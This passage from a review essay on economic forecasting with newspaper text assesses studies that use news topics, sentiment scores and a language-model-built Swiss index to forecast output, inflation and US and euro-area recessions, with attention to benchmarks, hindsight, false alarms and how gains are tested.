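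Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that news predicts consumption better because households make most consumption decisions, while professionals make most investment decisions. This would match Larsen and colleagues' finding that news topics predicted households' inflation expectations but not those of professional forecasters. But Ellingsen and colleagues assume this division between households and professionals and do not test it.

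The choice of news source fits poorly with the explanation that news works by reaching households. The archive includes articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, but most households never read a Dow Jones newswire, whose customers are mainly traders and other professionals. If the explanation were right, a popular newspaper or television should be a better source, and the newswire should improve forecasts of investment at least as much as forecasts of consumption. The explanation could still hold if the same stories reach households later through other media.

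The topics that mattered most for consumption are also less about households than their names suggest. In a random forest given both data sets, the ten most important predictors included four news topics: "Personal finance", "Bond market", "Negotiation" and "Health care". The top stems in "Personal finance" are "loan", "real", "asset", "trust", "save", "deposit" and "estat". In American business news from 1985 to 1995, these words seem to come more from coverage of savings banks and property lending than of family budgets. The topic may therefore measure how easily people can borrow, which affects their spending whether or not they read the news.

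A simpler explanation is that the hard data are better suited to predicting investment. FRED-MD has many series on manufacturing and employment, and the ten most important predictors of investment all came from the hard data, led by employment in goods-producing industries and weekly hours in manufacturing. For the next quarter, the hard-data models reduced the autoregression's RMSE by 7% to 16% for investment but only 2% to 5% for consumption, which made them easier for news-based forecasts to beat on consumption. But the news-based forecasts also improved more on the autoregression for consumption, reducing its next-quarter RMSE by 9% to 12%, compared with at most 5% for investment.

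Researchers could test the household explanation by adding surveys of household expectations to the hard data and checking whether the advantage of news shrinks. They could also repeat the comparison with a popular newspaper and a newswire, using the same algorithms for both.

### Against professional forecasters

The average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was more accurate than the best news-based forecast in all 27 comparisons. The news-based RMSE was 9% to 20% higher for consumption, 38% to 54% higher for investment and 13% to 39% higher for GDP. The gap was significant in one of the nine comparisons for consumption, all nine for investment and, at the 10% level, seven of the nine for GDP.

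The hard-data models were also less accurate than the professionals, with an RMSE 3% to 29% higher for consumption and 15% to 40% higher for GDP. The professionals' lead is therefore not much evidence against newspaper text in particular. Professionals can combine official figures, news and their own judgement, whereas each of these models used only one kind of data.

More recent news narrowed the gap only slightly. The news-based RMSE for current consumption was 20% above the professionals' when the models ran at the end of the first month, and 16% above it when they ran at the end of the third, well after the survey.

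Ellingsen and colleagues do not run an encompassing test, so they leave open whether news could improve the survey forecasts. The insignificant gaps for consumption do not show that the two forecasts are equally accurate, since even a 20% difference in RMSE was not significant.

### Adding sentiment to hard data

*Forecasting with Economic News* tests what news adds to hard data, using 6.6 million articles from six US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It scores the tone of the words connected to each of six subjects: the economy, the financial sector, inflation, manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment. The benchmark uses past values of the variable being forecast and three published indices that summarize many economic and financial series. Two of the indices did not exist when the test period began in 2002, so the benchmark was, if anything,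 slightly too strong.

The researchers added one sentiment measure at a time and also averaged the six resulting forecasts. They tested the forecasts in real time to the end of 2019, at many horizons from just before the official release to four quarters ahead for GDP, or four months ahead for the monthly variables. To avoid picking a lucky horizon, they used a test of average superior predictive ability, which assesses accuracy over all the horizons together. The p-values in the table are the probabilities of getting such a favourable result by chance.

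| Target | Largest reduction in RMSE at any horizon | p-value, average of six forecasts | Measures significant on their own at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 5.5% | 0.143 | None |
| Industrial production | 1.2% | 0.006 | Manufacturing, monetary policy, unemployment |
| Payroll employment | 2.7% | 0.010 | Economy |
| Consumer prices | 5.5% | 0.020 | Financial sector |

The averages are the best evidence because the researchers did not have to choose a subject. Their improvements for industrial production and employment would remain significant even after dividing the 5% threshold by four to allow for the four targets. The improvements are small, however. GDP has one of the largest reductions in error but the weakest test result, which is unsurprising with 72 quarters of data instead of 216 months.

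I would be more cautious about the individual measures. Five of the 24 were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. It makes sense that the tone of news about the economy helps predict employment, but it is harder to explain why news about the financial sector predicts consumer prices when news about inflation does not (p = 0.79).

For GDP, the timing resembles what Ellingsen and colleagues found for consumption. In regressions on the full period, sentiment mattered two to four quarters ahead, and official figures replaced it as the useful predictor as the release approached. For consumer prices, by contrast, sentiment was significant only in the last few months. The horizon at which news helps most therefore seems to depend on the variable being forecast.

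The paper also compares its six measures with the sentiment index of Shapiro and colleagues. The average of the six measures' forecasts was significantly more accurate than the index's forecast for all four targets, but averaging cancels some of the errors in individual forecasts, and the index provided only one. Individually, none of the six measures predicted GDP significantly better than the index, and only the financial-sector measure predicted consumer prices significantly better.

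In *Business News and Business Cycles*, Bybee, Kelly and colleagues (2021) fitted a topic model to the *Wall Street Journal* and added its topics to a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of itself and the others. They report that news text adds substantially to modelling the economy. According to Macro Hive's summary of the study, *Unlocking Textual Data Through Machine Learning Methods*, a jump in articles about recession significantly predicted changes in output and employment.

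In a vector autoregression, "predicted" usually means that a coefficient or an estimated response was significant in the data used to fit the model. That is useful evidence of how news and the economy move together, but a forecaster who used the equations at the time could still have lost accuracy. The topics also came from 800,000 articles from all of 1984–2017, so the topics used for a given date could reflect later events. The study's most quoted figure, that attention to news topics explains 25% of stock market returns, has the same limitation, because explaining returns is easier than forecasting them. The version published in 2024 does say that Bybee and colleagues can forecast market returns, but that result is about share prices, not output.

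### A Swiss index made with a language model

In *Measuring economic outlook in the news*, Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss National Bank built a monthly index called NEOS from an archive of 27 million articles in 159 news outlets. In a test on Swiss GDP, the index was much more accurate than an older text method applied to the same archive. To build it, they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 128 articles with a clearly positive economic outlook and 128 with a clearly negative one. A smaller model turned each article into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers trained a logistic regression to separate the two groups, then used it to score about 3 million real articles on the economy.

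The test covers year-on-year GDP growth for the current quarter and the next two. The benchmark forecasts growth from its latest known value, and the news-based model adds only the index. Beck and colleagues measure accuracy by the mean absolute error (the average size of a miss), which gives large misses less weight than RMSE does. The table shows each error relative to the benchmark's, with the Diebold–Mariano p-value in brackets.

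| Indicator added | Current quarter | Next quarter | Quarter after next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEOS | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.05) |
| Word list, same archive | 1.00 (0.49) | 0.97 (0.41) | 0.93 (0.30) |
| Survey of manufacturers | 0.94 (0.22) | 0.85 (0.16) | 0.84 (0.09) |

The gap between the first two rows suggests that how a researcher reads the articles can matter a great deal. The word list was translated from English and covered only the German articles, which probably put it at some disadvantage.

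The gains of 12% to 22% are larger than those in the American studies, but the benchmark also leaves more room for improvement. Annual growth is roughly the sum of four quarterly growth rates, and a forecaster estimating the current quarter already knows three of them. The benchmark uses only the sum of those three rates and an older one, so useful information is lost. The gains were also smaller in separate tests starting in 2009 and 2014.

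Beck and colleagues tested whether the index adds to existing indicators by putting it in one regression with past growth, two surveys and two other text measures. The index was significant for both future quarters, with or without the pandemic years. This is good evidence that it contains information the others lack, although it is a full-sample result and the regression did not include a broad set of hard data.

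More recent news improved the index's average accuracy surprisingly little. Adding news from the first three weeks of a quarter's last month left the relative error for the current quarter unchanged at 0.88. Daily updates may still be valuable when a shock arrives suddenly.

The index may reflect hindsight, because the model that wrote the training articles had been trained on text about the crises in the test period. The researchers replaced its articles with 256 real ones from 2012, and the resulting index had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. But they chose the real articles by taking the highest and lowest scores from the original model, which explains part of the close match. The embedding model is also recent, and replacing the training articles doesn't remove what it may have learned from later text.

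### Forecasting extreme outcomes

A central bank may care less about the most likely growth rate than about the risk of a very bad one. Adämmer and colleagues therefore forecast quantiles. The 10% quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below one time in ten. Their score for a forecast q of the quantile τ, when the outcome is y, is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is at or below q

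and lower is better. At τ = 0.10, an outcome one point above the forecast costs 0.1, but an outcome one point below it costs 0.9. The forecaster does best by setting q low enough that outcomes rarely fall below it.

One study made monthly forecasts of US employment, industrial production, consumer prices and consumer sentiment from August 1999 to December 2021. Each model used either 98 FRED-MD indicators alone, the indicators and 80 topics, or the indicators, the topics and a tone-adjusted version of each topic. Adding text improved many forecasts of unusually high or low outcomes (the tails of the distribution), but did much less for forecasts of the middle. For inflation, the best linear model with all the predictors beat a simple autoregression in both tails for the current month, and in the upper tail one month ahead. Text seemed to improve forecasts of high inflation even more at six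 and twelve months ahead.

This result matters to anyone worried about inflation risk, but the significance tests behind it are weaker than they look. They compare the linear models with the autoregression, so a significant result could come entirely from the hard data. The two shorter horizons also involve 504 such comparisons (seven quantiles, four targets, two horizons, three models and three sets of predictors). At the 10% level used in the paper, about 50 would appear significant by chance if all the forecasts were equally accurate. The 269 months should also contain only about 13 outcomes above the 95% quantile, some of them from the same episode.

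*Forecasting with Economic News* offers only partial support. Its average forecasts were significantly better than the benchmark at the 10% quantile for all three monthly variables, but also at the median. For inflation, the improvement was not statistically significant only in the upper tail (p = 0.17).

Adämmer and colleagues obtained even more accurate forecasts with methods that allow for non-linear relations, such as a quantile version of the random forest. Text improved these methods less than it improved the linear ones. The researchers suggest that the news topics may have partly made up for the linear models' inability to capture non-linear relations. If so, some of the apparent value of news would come from the limits of the linear models.

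In contrast to Ellingsen and colleagues, they found that tone-adjusted topics improved the forecasts, perhaps because they added these to the plain topics instead of replacing them. They also scored every article separately, using a word list made for economic text. The tone-adjusted topics clearly improved forecasts of very low consumer sentiment. This is consistent with households responding to gloomy news, but journalists and households could also be reacting to the same events.

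The researchers also refitted the topic model with the benefit of hindsight, using a vocabulary drawn from the whole period, but the forecasts did not become more accurate overall. At least for these two newspapers, freezing the vocabulary made little difference to accuracy.

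## Whether the advantage holds in recessions

Economists claim both that news-based forecasts of inflation or output beat their benchmarks by more during recessions and that news can predict recessions. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. For example, an index of pessimism in newspapers might reliably predict recessions but not help forecast how far prices will fall during them.

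### Evidence for a larger gain in bad times

Hong and colleagues report that their inflation forecasts from *Wall Street Journal* topics beat the benchmarks "especially during recession periods". How much this result means depends on the benchmarks, which the abstract doesn't name. US consumer prices rose by 5.6% in the year to July 2008 and fell by 2.1% in the following year. A random walk forecast based on the July figure would have predicted 5.6% again and missed by 7.7 percentage points. When errors are squared, that miss counts as much as 59 misses of one point. A constant forecast of 2.5% would have missed by only 4.6 points, much less than the random walk, without using any news. The same caution applies to Larsen and colleagues' finding that news became better at predicting inflation in 2007–2009.

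In one example from Kalamara and colleagues, a neural network using the *Daily Mail*'s vocabulary forecast British GDP growth three months ahead with an RMSE of 0.80, compared with 1.19 for an autoregression. They also compared squared errors from 2002 to 2018 for three algorithms and found that most of the gain came from the financial crisis. The best of the simpler word counts showed the same pattern. Kalamara and colleagues repeated the finding in a 2024 presentation. They suggest that fast-moving developments may appear in newspapers first, or that news and the economy affect each other more strongly in a crisis.

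But that plot covers only one British recession. The researchers also refitted the autoregression on the latest 36 months each time, so when the crisis began, it had been fitted to little except steady growth. Some of the gain is probably due to this benchmark's poor forecasts.

Ellingsen and colleagues make a more demanding comparison because they test news against hard data. They plotted running totals of the differences in squared error for estimates of the current quarter. News gave smaller errors than hard data during and after the 2007–2009 recession for both consumption and GDP, and slightly smaller errors in the 2001 recession for consumption. The running total for consumption already favored news before 2007, so recessions don't account for the whole advantage. For investment, hard data gave smaller errors well before the 2007–2009 recession and again after it.

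Whether news forecasts do better in a recession depends on what they are compared with. For consumption in the 2007–2009 recession, news did unusually well against hard data but unusually badly against professional forecasters. Almost all of the professionals' lead over news came from that recession. Ellingsen and colleagues explain that people can adapt their forecasts quickly, while a model relies on averages over a long period.

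*Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment*, by Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz, used articles from 15 newspapers and examined both the financial crisis and the pandemic. It found that general-purpose measures of sentiment performed better during unexpected events than measures designed for economics. This makes sense for the pandemic, which began as a health story and would have been hard to anticipate when compiling an economic word list. Non-linear models could help with extreme movements in growth, but only with enough training data. The clearest gain from text came early in the quarter, before other indicators were available, and that advantage also exists in ordinary times.

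In the other study, *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy*, Medina Magro and Saiz built an index of the direction of inflation news. The index reached its lowest point in December 2008 and then turned upwards, about a year before inflation did. They also report that it predicted the later energy-driven surge better than consensus forecasts or households' expectations. Two well-timed turning points are encouraging, but such leads are easy to find in a chart once the outcome is known.

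### Testing for a larger gain

A simple test uses d, the benchmark's squared error minus that of the news-based forecast. The researcher regresses d on an indicator that equals 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise:

d(t+h) = a + b × recession(t+h) + error

The average gain is a in expansions and a + b in recessions. News helped in recessions if a + b is positive, and it helped more than in expansions only if b is also positive.

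Even then, a positive b can be misleading, because all forecasts have larger errors in recessions. Suppose news always reduces RMSE by 10%, which reduces mean squared error by 19%. If the benchmark's mean squared error is 1 in expansions and 9 in recessions, the average d is 0.19 in expansions and 1.71 in recessions. The estimate of b is then 1.52, although the relative RMSE is 0.90 in both periods. Plots of squared errors, including the British one, have the same problem. Researchers should report the relative RMSE separately for recessions and expansions to show whether news is proportionally more useful in recessions.

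At long horizons, it also matters whether forecasts are labelled by the month they were made or the month they predict. A twelve-month forecast made in June 2009, the last month of the recession, covers a period of recovery, while one made in June 2007 covers the start of the slump. The first labelling tests whether news helps people who are already in a recession, and the second tests whether it helps people approaching one.

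A cumulative plot shows the timing without any recession dates. It adds up the d's so far:

C(T) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T)

A steadily climbing line means that news has a consistent advantage, but if the line is flat except for one large step, the advantage came from a single episode. Some authors, including Ellingsen and colleagues, subtract the errors in the opposite order, so a rising line means that the forecasts from hard data were more accurate.

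Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, developed formal tests for gains that depend on economic conditions. In a simple version, the recession dates give way to an observable quantity, such as GDP growth, and a threshold c:

d(t+h) = a + b × [1 if growth(t) is below c, otherwise 0] + error

The researcher doesn't know c and estimates it by trying many values, and the tests allow for this search. In one application of these tests, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did not help predict US stock returns on average, but it beat the benchmark when GDP growth was low. News could be useful in the same way. However, Kalamara and colleagues and Ellingsen and colleagues base their findings about crises on plots, and neither study tests whether the gain was significantly larger in those periods.

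### Few recessions, and late dates for them

Any such test has few recessions to draw on. From August 1999 to late 2025, the United States had 28 recession months: eight in 2001, 18 in 2008–2009 and two in 2020. Almost two-thirds of them fall in the 2008–2009 recession, when the same run of bank failures and falling oil prices affected successive forecast errors.

A test that counts each recession as one observation can't reach the 5% level with only three recessions, even if the news forecasts beat the benchmark in all of them. If the two were equally good, so that each recession was a coin toss, the news forecasts would still win all three 12.5% of the time. Reaching the 5% level would take five wins out of five, which has a probability of about 3%. A test that counts months can produce a much smaller p-value, but a significant result may show only that the news forecasts did well in 2008.

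Recession dates are also announced too late to use. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end. Since 1979, it has announced the start of a recession an average of about seven months after it began, and the end about fifteen months after it ended, according to *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026). It announced the recession that followed the December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008, when 11 of the recession's 18 months were over. It announced the 2001 recession in that recession's last month, and the 2020 recession after it had ended.

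A forecaster who planned to use news "in recessions" would therefore have switched far too late. A usable rule has to depend on something known at the time, such as a rise in unemployment. The regression then becomes a version of Giacomini and White's conditional test and may well give a weaker result than one based on the official dates.

### Why judging only bad times rewards pessimists

Selecting the recession months after the event causes another problem, even with plenty of data. Suppose growth is 3% in nine years out of ten and −1% in the tenth, and nobody can tell in advance which year that will be. A sensible forecaster predicts the average, 2.6%, every year, while a pessimist always predicts zero.

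| Forecaster | Squared error, good year | Squared error, recession | Average over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible (2.6%) | 0.16 | 12.96 | 1.44 |
| Pessimist (0%) | 9.00 | 1.00 | 8.20 |

A pessimistic forecaster looks very good if forecasts are judged only on recessions. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this the *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the public pays attention to forecasts only after a disaster, the best way to earn a reputation is to always predict one.

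They propose keeping every period in the test and using a score that puts more weight on the outcomes of interest. The quantile score that Adämmer and colleagues used for extreme outcomes is one such score. At the 10% quantile, it penalises a forecaster who fails to allow for a slump, but also one who sets the bad case too low every month. Another option is to select months by what was known beforehand, such as all those with unusually gloomy news, whether or not a recession followed.

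A model that overreacts whenever a newspaper's tone worsens would look good in 2008 and bad in years when the tone worsened but no recession followed, so the evidence has to include those false alarms. A newspaper that is always gloomy doesn't create this problem by itself, because the intercept of a regression removes a constant bias.

### Predicting the recession itself

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco counted the false alarms in recession forecasts, comparing forecasts from more than 130 hard indicators, mostly in FRED-MD, with forecasts from nine soft ones. Six soft indicators come from the University of Michigan's survey of households. The other three are the newspaper sentiment index of Shapiro and colleagues, an index of articles about economic policy uncertainty, and the tone of the Beige Book, a report on local business conditions that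 the Federal Reserve publishes eight times a year.

At the end of each month from August 1999, the researchers took the data vintage of that date and compressed each group of indicators into a few factors. They gave more weight to indicators that had been better at predicting past recessions. A logit model then turned a weighted sum z of the factors into a probability:

probability of recession = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

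The researchers estimated the weights with an elastic net, using data from 1980 onwards, and repeated the whole procedure every month. At the main horizon, the model predicted whether the economy would be in recession in at least one of the next six months. This was true for 43 of the 316 forecast dates up to November 2025: 13 around the 2001 recession, 23 around the 2008–2009 recession and seven around the 2020 recession. They counted a probability of 25% or more as a warning.

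| Six months ahead | Soft data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, recession followed | 23 | 17 |
| No warning, recession followed | 20 | 26 |
| Warning, no recession | 64 | 17 |
| No warning, no recession | 209 | 256 |

Precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of the target months that had a warning:

precision = correct warnings / all warnings

recall = correct warnings / all months followed by a recession

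For soft data, precision was 23/87, or 0.26, and recall was 23/43, or 0.53. For hard data, they were 0.50 and 0.40. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Hard data had the higher F1 score, 0.44 against 0.35 for soft data. But when the researchers raised the threshold to 50%, soft data scored higher, 0.47 against 0.21. The table, calculated from the study's results at the two thresholds, shows why by sorting the months by predicted probability and listing how often a recession followed.

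| Predicted probability | Soft data: recession followed | Hard data: recession followed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 20 of 229 months | 26 of 282 months |
| 25% to 50% | 2 of 41 months | 11 of 20 months |
| 50% or more | 21 of 46 months | 6 of 14 months |

A recession followed only two of the 41 warnings that soft data gave between 25% and 50%. Above 50%, soft data gave 21 correct warnings and 25 false ones, which is fairly close to the 17 correct and 17 false warnings that hard data gave at the 25% threshold. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues conclude that soft data "cast a wider net". That is true at 25%, but much of the difference disappears once each model has a threshold that suits it, although choosing those thresholds now relies on hindsight.

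The six extra months that soft data caught at the 25% threshold are also weak evidence, because they may not be separate successes. Soft data gave a clear signal in the mild recession of 2001, which hard data largely missed. Hard data gave the earlier hint in mid-2007, when they put the risk of recession at about 20%, but by December the estimate from soft data had reached 66% while the estimate from hard data was still near 20%. Neither model signalled the 2020 recession before it began, and no reasonable model could have been expected to.

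### Combining soft and hard data

A third model used both kinds of data and had the best F1 score one, three and six months ahead, at both thresholds. At six months it scored 0.50 with the 25% threshold and 0.56 with the 50% threshold. It did poorly twelve months ahead. With the 25% threshold it scored 0.30, while a forecaster who warned of recession every month would have scored about 0.33.

The combined model often estimated a lower risk of recession than soft data alone when hard data showed little sign of one. In March 2003, around the start of the Iraq war, the estimated risk was 70% from soft data alone, 5% from hard data and 27% from the combined model. In late 2011, during the European debt crisis, the estimate from soft data was above 60%, while the combined estimate fell from 28% to 10%.

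The best-known false alarm came in 2022, when households were very gloomy while employment and output kept growing. Commentators called it a "vibecession". In July the soft-data model put the risk of recession at 61%, the hard-data model put it near zero, and the combined model put it at 13%. The researchers split the combined forecast into contributions from each group of indicators and found that soft data multiplied the odds of recession by about ten. That alone would have raised the risk from a baseline of 9% to 50%, but housing, the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) and other financial conditions lowered it.

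This filter later failed. By December 2024 the yield curve also signalled a recession, and in April 2025, when worries about trade policy grew, the combined forecast reached 47%. The study's data to May 2026 show no recession, although the most recent months are provisional because the dating committee identifies recessions with a delay.

The combined model's greatest success is harder to explain. In September 2007 its estimate of recession risk was 88%, though soft data alone gave 25% and hard data alone 21%. If the two were independent evidence, and recessions occurred in 14% of cases, as they did in the test months, combining them would give only about 36%. The rest must come from the different weights the indicators received when the model used both sets. In the combined model, most of the early signal came from housing and the yield curve, which the hard-data model also included. The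 forecast was right, but one that depends so heavily on re-estimated weights might not do as well next time.

### Earlier information or different information?

Soft data could help because they arrive sooner. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues tested this by giving the models hard data that no forecaster had at the time. One version added the figures published in the following month, and another used today's fully revised data. If soft data help only because they arrive sooner, adding them to these better hard data should not improve the forecasts.

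The researchers computed precision and recall at every possible threshold, rather than choosing one, and took the area under the resulting curve (PR-AUC). A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.14 at six months. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much adding soft data raised the score.

| Hard data used | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
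| As known at the time | +0.158 | +0.122 | +0.081 | +0.067 |
| With the next month's releases | +0.029 | +0.039 | +0.003 | −0.040 |
| Fully revised | +0.030 | +0.068 | +0.006 | −0.150 |

The researchers conclude that soft data are useful for both reasons, because some gain remains at horizons up to six months. But the sizes of the gains suggest that timing matters much more. Waiting one month for the hard data removes about four-fifths of the gain at the one-month horizon, two-thirds at three months and nearly all of it at six.

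The remaining gains may also be noise. When the researchers gave the combined model the later hard data, its score fell from 0.768 to 0.692 at one month and from 0.559 to 0.502 at six. Better data should not make a good model worse, so differences of 0.05 or more can probably arise by chance in a test with three recessions. The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons. Early information is still valuable to someone forecasting in real time, whether or not later hard data would provide the same information.

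### What the newspapers contribute

Most of the soft indicators in this study come from households, so the results so far show little about newspapers. The researchers separated the sources by removing one at a time from the combined model. These are the PR-AUC scores:

| Months ahead | Hard data only | Hard data and the three text measures | Hard data and the household survey | Hard data, survey and text |
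|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.746 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.549 | 0.651 | 0.653 |
| 6 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.543 | 0.559 |
| 12 | 0.315 | 0.411 | 0.329 | 0.382 |

Up to six months ahead, the text measures added almost nothing to hard data, while the household survey accounted for most of the gain. Removing only the newspaper sentiment index from the full model raised the score slightly at all three of these horizons, for example from 0.653 to 0.688 at three months. Households get much of their economic information from the media, so the survey may contain some of the same news in a more useful form.

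At twelve months, by contrast, hard data with text had the highest of the four scores. This fits the finding by Hong and colleagues that news is most useful at long horizons, though their target was inflation. The support is weak, because hard data alone reached 0.429 with the next month's releases, so adding the three text measures helped about as much as waiting a month for new data.

The results may also reflect some hindsight. The articles and Beige Book reports existed at the time, but researchers built the three indices between 2016 and 2024, after most of the recessions in the test. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they checked that soft data still helped without any text.

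### False alarms since 2021

The Beige Book has been tested on its own over a longer period. The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* used FinBERT to score the report from each of the twelve Federal Reserve districts, leaving out neutral sentences, and averaged the scores. The researchers fitted a logit model to data from 1970 to 1984, then estimated the probability of a recession after each new Beige Book up to September 2025. The district average worked better than the Beige Book's national summary, probably because it picks up regional slumps that the summary leaves out.

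For the current month, the model had an AUC of 0.96. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen recession month gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen expansion month, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Until the end of 2021, the few false alarms came close to the beginning or end of a real recession. Since then, the model has signalled a recession in November 2022, October and November 2023, and April 2025, but no recession followed.

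The tariffs announced on 2 April 2025 clearly caused the last of these, and sentiment fell sharply in all twelve districts after the announcement. The earlier two seem to reflect a change in what makes business leaders gloomy. Before 2021, sentiment improved with GDP growth and worsened with inflation. Afterwards, neither had a statistically significant effect, while the estimated effect of the Federal Reserve's interest rate was five times as large as before. A few years of data aren't enough to show whether this change is permanent. But a model fitted to earlier decades would wrongly predict falling output from this gloom, even if FinBERT classified the sentences accurately.

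When recessions are rare, a model can have a high AUC even though most of its warnings are false. In the San Francisco study, the soft-data model's 64 false alarms were 74% of its warnings but only 23% of the months without a recession, and AUC uses the second of these rates. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to act on a warning.

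### Recession probabilities from newspapers alone

Two studies from the ECB use newspaper text without a household survey. Ferrari and Le Mezo (2021), in *Text-based recession probabilities*, built an index of US economic activity from text and put it into a standard recession model, where it predicted recessions better than the yield curve at horizons of up to eight months. The yield curve is a good benchmark because short-term rates have often risen above long-term ones before a recession. But it is only one indicator, and the San Francisco study shows that it is much harder for text to improve on a broad set of hard data.

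Medina Magro and Saiz estimated daily probabilities of recession for the euro area from German, French, Italian and Spanish newspapers. They looked for words such as "improve" or "slow" within five words of an economic term and classified each article by the direction that appeared in more of its sentences. They also measured the share of economic articles containing the word "recession". The model had an AUC of 0.93 when tested on the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic. It gave false signals in 2019 and 2022, but they were briefer and weaker than those in real recessions.

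Two crises are too few to estimate such a figure precisely, and the test mainly measures whether newspaper text can show that the economy is already in a recession. Newspapers use the word "recession" more once a slump is under way. Detecting a current recession can still be useful because official dating takes so long, but it is much easier than forecasting one six months ahead.

The euro-area model, the Beige Book and the San Francisco soft-data model all gave false recession signals in 2022. These should not count as three independent failures, because they all occurred in the same year of high inflation and rising interest rates. Until 2021, gloomy news usually coincided with weak output. In 2022, much of the gloom was about prices, so the tone that caused the false signals might have helped forecast inflation.
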